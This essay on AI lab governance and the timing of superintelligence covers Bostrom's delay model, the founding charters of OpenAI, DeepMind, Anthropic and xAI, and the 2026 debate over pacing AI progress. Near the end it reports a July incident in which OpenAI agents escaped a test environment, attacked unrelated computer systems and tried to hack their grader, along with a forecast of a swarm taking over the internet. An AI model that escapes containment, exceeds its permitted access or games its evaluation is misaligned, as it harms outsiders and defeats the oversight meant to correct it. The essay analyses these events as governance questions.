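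| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, there is little point in waiting. The best launch date also depends on how much people value later years of their lives. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately if people value every year equally, but to wait 29 years if they value each year 3% less than the one before.

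In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumed that safety research would go fastest once researchers had the finished system to study. He therefore suggested an approach he called "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which meant reaching that stage quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before fully releasing the system.

The short waits in the table depend heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom converted 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual rate of 0.77%. With the actual rate in his formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about 11 years. The 11-year figure is too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. But Bostrom's assumption makes the first years of a delay look much deadlier than they would be.

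Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent (*Full speed ahead*). Readers on LessWrong objected that people now alive also care about their children and about humanity's survival. Others there pointed out that some outcomes could be worse than death, and that ordinary medical research might extend lives without the same danger.

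Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, not the view he would endorse all things considered. He agreed that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait. He also pointed out that people love their parents as well as their children, and that parents have more to gain from a shorter wait.

### Whether AI successors would count

The calculations so far treat a future in which AI replaces humanity as a total loss. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly disagreed. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that Page called him a "speciesist" in 2015, meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life, and that OpenAI exists because of that insult. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that Musk also testified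 that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived.

The story helped Musk's case because he was presenting himself as wanting OpenAI to protect humanity. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that he also acknowledged running a for-profit AI company. He did not invent the quarrel for the trial. The physicist Max Tegmark, who witnessed an argument between Musk and Page, had described Page's accusation in a 2017 book.

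Page's reported view would reverse Bostrom's conclusion. If AI successors would live just as well as humanity's descendants, someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing would not think a takeover made the future worse. They would still regret the deaths of the 8.3 billion people now alive, but by Bostrom's figures, a delay of a thousandth of a second would lose more potential lives than that. No reduction in the risk of a takeover would then justify waiting even one second.

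Even slight doubt about whether AIs would feel anything restores the case for waiting. If there is a 1% chance that our AI successors would feel nothing, a takeover would destroy 1% of the future's value in expectation. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of takeover by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. But the doubt would matter less if AIs might live much better lives than humans.

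Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who has advised Musk's company xAI, fears that utilitarians will reason this way. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that utilitarians count wellbeing equally in every species, so they would want to give the resources to AI systems if those systems could turn electricity into happiness more efficiently than people can. He cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise that gives such minds 99.99% of resources and humans the rest.

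Some people openly want AI to replace humanity. Hendrycks quotes Rich Sutton, a leading computer scientist, as saying that human extinction would be OK if people were holding the universe back. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor". Hendrycks also cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch, based on his own impressions rather than a survey, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and another 5% because they expect it to be fitter for survival.

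The Effective Altruism Forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* called the article well informed and said effective altruists must be ready to answer it. An earlier post there, *The standard case for delaying AI*, suggests one answer. It accepts that a consistent utilitarian has no built-in preference for a human future over an AI one, but says extinction would still be a moral disaster for the people who died. Most people would likewise refuse to replace one country's population with happier people from elsewhere, without thinking the newcomers' lives mattered less.

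Hendrycks shows that utilitarian premises can lead to replacement, but he gives little evidence that anyone at an AI company has acted on that conclusion. He relies partly on friendships and marriages between company leaders and effective altruists, and he concedes that perhaps none of these leaders want extinction. Many people close to effective altruism use Bostrom's 2003 argument to support caution.

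As an alternative, Hendrycks proposes "Eigenism", in which people care more about those they are more closely connected to. Humans would then not have to make way for happier machines, but the view could also allow founders to put their own families or countries first when they expose strangers to danger.

### What the calculation leaves out

The break-even figure doesn't show that a delay would reduce the risk. A company could spend the year making its system more powerful instead of safer. Bostrom warns that a pause might come too early to be useful, or that chips and algorithms might keep improving during it, causing AI to advance in a sudden and more dangerous leap when the pause ends. If waiting increases the risk, people who count future generations have more reason to oppose it than those who count only the living.

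A company that pauses for a year may delay the technology by less than that, because its rivals may keep working. If a competitor is two months behind, the world gets a comparable system about two months later than it otherwise would. Roughly a sixth as many lives are lost to the delay as in a full year, but there is also only about a sixth as much extra time for safety research, and the competitor may be less careful. Founders who believe their rivals are reckless therefore have a reason to hurry, as do founders who simply want to win.

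Bostrom's comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but a few companies could expose 8.3 billion people to the same gamble without asking them. Bostrom replied that the calculation can inform the decision whoever makes it. But who decides matters, because the old and the sick have more to gain from speed than the young and healthy. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept even more.

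Adding up lives also treats a death from disease the same as a death that a company causes. Many people think it is wrong for a doctor to endanger one patient without permission, even to save two others. Anyone who applies that rule to AI could object to releasing a dangerous system even when the release is expected to save more lives than it takes.

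## Founding beliefs written into the structure of AI labs

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and most of them also feared that somebody else would build it first. They turned some of these fears into rules, which they wrote into sale conditions, charters and public policies. Outsiders can often check whether a company followed these rules.

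### DeepMind's search for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence two years earlier. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen.

The belief also helped DeepMind raise money. In 2010 most investors thought human-level AI was science fiction. Hassabis and Legg spoke that year at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky introduced them to one of its backers, Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal. Thiel's fund put about £1.4 million into the company.

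When Google offered to buy DeepMind in 2014, the founders set two safety conditions: nobody could use their technology for military purposes, and an independent board would oversee any general AI they built. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the founders had turned down a higher offer from Facebook because it refused these conditions, and sold to Google for $650 million.

Google never disclosed who sat on the ethics board. The board reportedly met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk took part, and a few months later he helped launch a rival lab. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence under a legal structure partly modelled on a non-profit. According to The Wall Street Journal, Google ended those talks in 2021. DeepMind had little to bargain with because Google owned it and paid for its computers. Google had written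 off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts in 2019 alone.

The ban on military work lasted longer. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should win. He may sincerely have changed his mind, but by then the company also wanted defence contracts. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to end its military work, so some staff still held the founders' original view after it had stopped binding the company.

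### OpenAI's founding emails and its charter

Tom's Hardware suggests that DeepMind's success was probably one of the main reasons for founding OpenAI, and the founders' private emails support this. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails released through litigation and by OpenAI itself. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. He worried that Hassabis could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, to create a dictatorship.

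The founders made OpenAI a non-profit so that no shareholder could demand a return from the technology. Its name suggested that it would also publish its research, but the founders had doubts about this almost from the start. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told Elon Musk that openness was useful for recruiting and that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

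The cost of computers soon made it hard for OpenAI to remain a non-profit. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware, according to emails published by OpenAI. Fortune (2024) puts Musk's donations at under $45 million and everyone else's at over $90 million, together a little over 1% of Sutskever's figure. All the founders accepted that they needed a company that could sell shares.

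OpenAI's founders fell out over who would control it. By OpenAI's account, which The Decoder summarises, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email that this could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. Musk called their message the final straw and told them either to leave or to keep OpenAI a non-profit. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the dispute as being about how best to avoid an AI dictatorship. Musk had co-founded OpenAI to prevent one, but two years later his partners thought he might become the dictator himself. He tried and failed to merge OpenAI into Tesla, and left the board in 2018.

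In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter saying it feared a race to build AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI's pledge to step aside and help a rival went against its own interests in a way few companies' promises do, but it was easy to avoid. OpenAI itself would decide whether the rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to success, and no outsider could enforce the pledge. It would also matter only if OpenAI were losing, when its investors would be least willing to help a competitor. Euronews (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, although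 they promise openness about future changes.

In 2019, OpenAI set up a company under its non-profit to raise money from investors, whose profits it capped. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and OpenAI told investors in the company's documents to think of their money as something like a donation. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had invested about $13 billion in total by 2023.

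### Why the board could not remove Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were Sutskever, the entrepreneurs Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, and the policy researcher Helen Toner. They had a clear legal right to dismiss him, since no investor had a vote. Within five days Altman had his job back, and all of them except D'Angelo had lost their seats.

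Zuckerberg survives shareholder revolts because he has most of the votes. Altman had no shares in OpenAI but still prevailed over its board, because the board had no legal control over what the company needed to operate. OpenAI's most valuable assets were its researchers, and California law voids almost all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to use much of its technology, so it could have continued much of the work.

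Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many also liked him, or had no reason to trust directors who would not explain themselves. The board gave no examples of his alleged dishonesty that week, even to OpenAI's staff. Sutskever had prepared a 52-page memo of complaints, much of it based on evidence from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. But Murati soon supported Altman's return, and Sutskever signed the employees' letter.

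A fuller explanation might have kept more of the staff, but the board's threat would still have defeated its own purpose. If the employees had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have built the same technology at a company with no duty to put humanity first. The directors could accept Altman or destroy the lab they were meant to control, and destroying it would probably not have made AI any safer. For a few days they looked for an alternative. Sutskever later testified that they had discussed merging with Anthropic and putting its leaders in charge, which is the closest OpenAI has come to acting on its promise to assist a safer project.

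The episode is stronger evidence about structure than about beliefs. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators described the dismissal as a revolt by people who feared AI. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. But a law firm that OpenAI hired concluded that the cause was a loss of trust, not a concern about product safety or the pace of development. Both accounts could be true, since a board must be able to trust what its chief executive says in order to oversee safety.

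### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit arm with a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit, and removed the profit caps. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft had about 27%. Before allowing the change, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the directors to consider only the mission, not profit, when deciding safety and security questions, and the foundation's safety committee can stop a release.

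A non-profit board therefore still has the final say, but its members have little independence from the company. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board, and that Altman selected the current board. A critic of the arrangement told the magazine that the directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He didn't expect them to do anything drastic soon, but thought governance had to work for decades, and that their successors might be less congenial.

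OpenAI's mission statement has also become less specific. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the versions in the company's filings and found that in 2024 OpenAI cut the text to a single sentence about benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety. The critic in Fortune thought the omission mattered less than it might seem. The attorneys general's conditions are probably more important because they are enforceable.

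Musk tried to undo the restructuring in court. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the mission he had funded, and Microsoft of helping them. According to Fortune (2026), he asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure and award $150 billion to a charitable trust. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it in May 2026 and dismissed his claims.

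Because the jurors found that Musk had filed his claims too late, they did not have to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding mission (Michigan Public, 2026). People who donate to a lab because of its stated purpose therefore still do not know how far American courts would protect that purpose. Musk was also poorly placed to raise the question of betrayal, because in 2017 he had wanted to create and run a for-profit company.

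### Who controls Anthropic

Before leaving OpenAI, the founders of Anthropic had watched its non-profit share power with Microsoft. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was more productive to start a company with people he trusted than to keep arguing against someone else's vision. He and his colleagues thought that a safety-focused lab needed to build leading models, partly to study them and partly to pressure competitors to copy its precautions.

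Anthropic's founders registered it as a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's filing to go public, says directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors can favour profit most of the time and still comply. Anthropic itself concluded that the legal form lets directors consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public.

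The Long-Term Benefit Trust was meant to fix this. It has five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Their main power is to choose a majority of the company's directors. In April 2026, for example, they appointed Vas Narasimhan, whom Anthropic introduced as head of the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

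loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who had chosen each director shortly before Anthropic filed to go public:

| Who elects | Seats | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred shareholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

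The trust's fourth director, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May. With his seat empty, the trust's appointees had three of six votes, and Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie. For several months, he and two other directors could have outvoted the appointees who were supposed to hold him to the mission. Nobody has shown that a vote divided that way, and the trustees could have ended the problem by filling the seat.

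The trust's membership has also shifted away from AI safety, the concern it was created to address. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees, left in 2024. Lichtenberg lists the four trustees in October 2026 as a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Experienced outsiders may be better than researchers at judging a chief executive, but they will depend more on the company's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

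A supermajority of stockholders could amend Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, according to the rules its designers described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that unless outsiders knew the size of that supermajority, they could not tell whether the trust could do anything investors disliked. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, according to loops.

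The share structure in the October 2026 filing gives the founders a majority of the ordinary votes, which makes them a more obvious limit on the trust than investors. It also gives employees special shares that carry votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads this structure as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, founders and staff have formal power much like the power OpenAI's staff used in practice in 2023. A sudden dismissal like Altman's would then be less likely to cause chaos, because everyone would know in advance who would win. But the trust could restrain the founders only while most of their colleagues agreed with it.

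### A promise to pause, revised eight times

Anthropic's founders also wrote down what would make them stop. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company would test its models for dangerous abilities and add stricter safeguards as the models crossed set levels. PC Gamer quotes the original text, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. The company has revised the policy eight times. Versions 3.1 and 3.3 mostly clarified or redefined terms, and the others made these main changes, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

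| Version | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Doubled the time between full evaluations to six months; the ability to self-replicate now led only to more tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
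| 3.0, February 2026 | Required public risk reports every three to six months | Dropped the promise to hold back dangerous models whatever rivals did |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Required the company to disclose when it removes material from a public risk report | Guaranteed the full report to at least 200 employees instead of nearly all staff |

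The early versions did affect what Anthropic built. To meet the policy's third safety level, it developed classifiers, which screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, and began using them in May 2025. The company also reported its own small breaches of the policy. One set of evaluations finished three days late, and others left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic, 2026). The company would have had little reason to publish this if it wanted only good publicity.

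The change in February 2026 was much larger than the others. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for abandoning this commitment. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. American politicians had become less interested in safety rules. One company might also be unable to reach the highest level of security, since the research organisation RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

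Anthropic's main argument for dropping its 2023 pause commitment was that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. The argument is serious and fits the founders' original reason for building leading models, but it was just as true in 2023. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while reckless ones carry on, had not yet arisen. It dropped the commitment before keeping it required a large sacrifice, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it.

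Anthropic has replaced its old promise with a commitment to delay a "highly capable" model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if all relevant competitors can show that their models are safe and it cannot yet do the same. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. For instance, if effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth.

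OpenAI had promised to stop competing if it fell behind a safer rival, whereas Anthropic promises to slow down when it is far ahead. Anthropic's promise is more practical because a leader can wait without losing its lead, but it no longer applies once a competitor gets close. Anthropic also has a strong incentive to reach the threshold. Mowshowitz reads its filing as saying that automating AI research is the core of its business, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

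GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, judged it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company would not follow. It also worried that other labs would use the change to excuse weakening their own commitments. The reports it welcomed still depend largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. The policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision, but the board and the trust must also approve the report if the main justification for going ahead is that competitors are just as dangerous.

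### Musk, xAI and the limits of a founder's ideology

Musk warned about AI before he founded any of his AI companies. In 2014 he said that building it was like "summoning the demon". In March 2023 he registered his own lab, xAI, in Nevada, and later that month he signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months.

In 2023, Elon Musk argued that his AI would be safer than others because an AI whose main goal was to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, since people are an interesting part of the universe. He also said that other companies were training their models to be politically correct, which he considered a dangerous way of teaching them to lie.

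The argument for honesty is more plausible than the argument for curiosity. A model that learns to deceive people for acceptable reasons might also deceive them for unacceptable ones, so honesty is a sensible aim. But a curious machine would not necessarily be kind. Biologists find frogs interesting and still dissect them. A curious machine might keep a few thousand people to study and use everyone else's land for its computers.

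Musk did not write the idea into a lasting legal structure. He registered xAI as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had given up this status by May 2024, while his first lawsuit against OpenAI for abandoning its mission was still pending. In March 2025 xAI bought X, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI had no foundation or trust that could object.

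xAI's chatbot, Grok, failed in public several times. In May 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an employee's unauthorised change to its instructions. In July, after xAI instructed it not to worry about offending the politically correct, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and removed the instructions. Users then found that the next version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering divisive questions.

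In the worst failure, around the start of 2026, people on X used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. X first restricted the feature to paying customers. It stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes only after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot and Britain's regulator had opened an investigation.

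None of these failures shows whether a truth-seeking AI would spare humanity. The first three suggest that a lab cannot easily make a model seek the truth when the lab's owner has strong opinions about what is true. The fourth, which was unrelated to truth, came from weak precautions against ordinary abuse, a harm Musk had treated as a low priority when he cut Twitter's moderators.

Elon Musk's fear of extinction did not make xAI more careful than its competitors. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company for releasing Grok 4 without the safety report that other leading labs normally publish with a new model. At the launch, Musk said that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. He had, however, supported a 2024 California bill that would have required large developers, including xAI, to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI opposed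 the bill, and the governor vetoed it. In September 2026, Musk again joined other AI leaders in calling for slower development.

Musk's belief that AI is dangerous has been fairly stable for more than a decade, but it does not explain what his companies did. While holding it, he helped found OpenAI as a non-profit, proposed absorbing it into Tesla, and started xAI, a commercial lab that gave up its public purpose within about a year. His distrust of whoever else might control AI explains more. He distrusted Page and Hassabis when he helped found OpenAI, and Altman when he founded xAI. Altman and Amodei started their labs for similar reasons, so a shared fear of dangerous AI has repeatedly led founders to start new companies that compete to build it.

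Distrust of rivals is hard to tell apart from a wish to be in charge, because both lead a founder to seek control. Musk's 2017 emails are the best evidence of what he wanted, since he wrote them in private, before OpenAI had made anyone rich. He was willing to let OpenAI remain a non-profit, which he thought was likely to fail, rather than let his partners run a company that might succeed.

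## What AI founders say about slowing down

In September 2026, most of the founders who had been racing to build AI said the whole industry should slow down. The debate followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who warned that the technology threatened humanity, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a plan for "pacing", which means slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Within nine hours the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The heads of Meta and the chip maker Nvidia publicly disagreed the following Tuesday. Because they all answered the same question in the same week, their reasoning is easier to compare than it would be in speeches from different years.

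### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued from four premises:

1. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation. This process, recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.
2. Today's AI agents already behave in ways that would be catastrophic if they were more capable.
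3. Extra time would now be useful, because researchers can study real misbehaviour in existing models.
4. Commercial competition makes companies less careful, so they should slow down together and let outsiders check that they have.

Amodei's main evidence for the second premise was an incident in July. A swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

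In *'All Together Now' in AI*, Parekh (2026) opposed the slowdown but praised this forecast as testable because Amodei had named a mechanism, a date and a cost. The forecast depends on agents becoming more capable without becoming better behaved. OpenAI had strong reason to prevent that after July, although Amodei noted that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

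The third premise is more doubtful. Amodei thought that an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Nobody has aligned a superintelligent system, so there is little evidence for either estimate.

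Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, including badges and company laptops. The evaluators could publish their findings without the company's editorial control, apart from redactions for reasons such as security. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step at once.

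In the second step, companies in democracies agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Parekh describes Amodei's preferred limit as a series of checkpoints. For instance, a model that could break out of the usual restricted test environments would need certified evidence of good behaviour before release.

The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought that a ban on using AI to make biological weapons was feasible, that shared testing before release was harder, and that a speed limit on self-improving AI was harder still. He considered a full global pause unlikely any time soon.

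In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but concluded that the industry should not police itself. This is a good objection to the first step while it remains voluntary, because a company that invites inspectors can also ask them to leave, but it is weaker against the second, in which Amodei himself asks governments to set limits.

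### Agreement from Altman, Musk and Hassabis

Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the same access as employees (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He argued that monitoring AI systems and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, take time and money. Progress would still be rapid, he wrote, but "slower than it otherwise could be", and the safety would be worth the delay. He added that American competitive pressure should not justify recklessness (ABC News, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

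Altman sees slowing down mainly as a side effect of doing safety work properly, while Amodei wants to limit speed itself. They also differed on how much they needed the government. Amodei asked for a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an exemption before acting. A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had said it would support common international rules on when development should slow or stop.

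Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026). He gave no reasons in it, though he had been giving them for twelve years.

Hassabis said the "direction is correct" but the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). His co-founder Legg called the proposal worth considering and said capabilities must not get ahead of safety (凤凰网, *DeepMind联合创始人警告*, 2026).

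In October, Hassabis sounded much less like Amodei on regulation. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal interview in which he said it would be wrong to regulate what people do not yet fully understand, and that bad rules do more harm than a lack of rules. This is consistent with wanting labs to slow down voluntarily, but Amodei's second step needs governments, so Hassabis had endorsed slowing down while doubting one of the main ways to achieve it. Two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, had written in September that competition might discourage companies from keeping their models' reasoning readable, and that regulation could help.

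### The argument that customers will keep AI safe

Zuckerberg thought the market already provided the discipline Amodei wanted. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote, so labs have a strong incentive to build agents that do what people ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He added that AI companies face "significant liability" for harm, and that each can slow down on its own when it needs to (ABC News, 2026, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*). As evidence, he said Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months to make it safe, without first asking competitors to do the same.

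Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, made a similar argument at a conference that Tuesday. He said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. His argument depends on companies noticing a danger before it does serious damage. The July incident is awkward for that argument because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing them.

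Zuckerberg's first premise is right about many kinds of failure. A company whose agent deletes its owner's files or books the wrong flight will lose customers, so it has good reason to fix the agent. This incentive works because the people harmed are the ones paying for the product.

Customers' ability to switch products doesn't protect other people from harm. Suppose a criminal pays for an agent and tells it to break into a hospital's records. If the agent obeys, it is aligned with its customer, and the hospital cannot protect itself by choosing another product. The people who used Grok to undress women in photographs also got what they asked for. In the July incident, the agents attacked outsiders during a test, before any customer could have switched to another product.

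Customers do not always stop using a product that harms them. Teenagers kept using Meta's apps during the years when, according to the states that sued the company, the apps were harming them.

Zuckerberg's point about liability partly addresses the problem of outsiders, because a hospital can sue. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion caused $500 billion of damage, its owners could lose at most $100 billion and the victims would bear the rest, so the owners would have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. In November, Amodei wrote that he didn't think liability alone could ensure safety and that he wanted regulation as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that liability was vital but insufficient.

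But Amodei also relies on something like a market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He wrote that those companies almost always became much more interested in that practice afterward. He calls this a "race to the top". He and Zuckerberg therefore agree that competition can reward safety, but disagree about whether the reward is large enough to offset the profit from going faster.

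Zuckerberg even shared Amodei's worry about self-improving AI. He wrote that one of the best ways to develop AI safely was to spend most computing power on serving people rather than on "racing towards recursive self-improvement". But a lab that wins that race could sell the best agents, and customers who bought them would reward the behaviour he warned against.

### Rivals who do not join

Amodei's plan has the opposite weakness, because it depends on companies and countries that may refuse to take part. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that if even one major developer stayed out, "we still face almost as much risk" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Meta had already declined, so a voluntary agreement would let it catch up and put pressure on the companies that had slowed down to speed up again.

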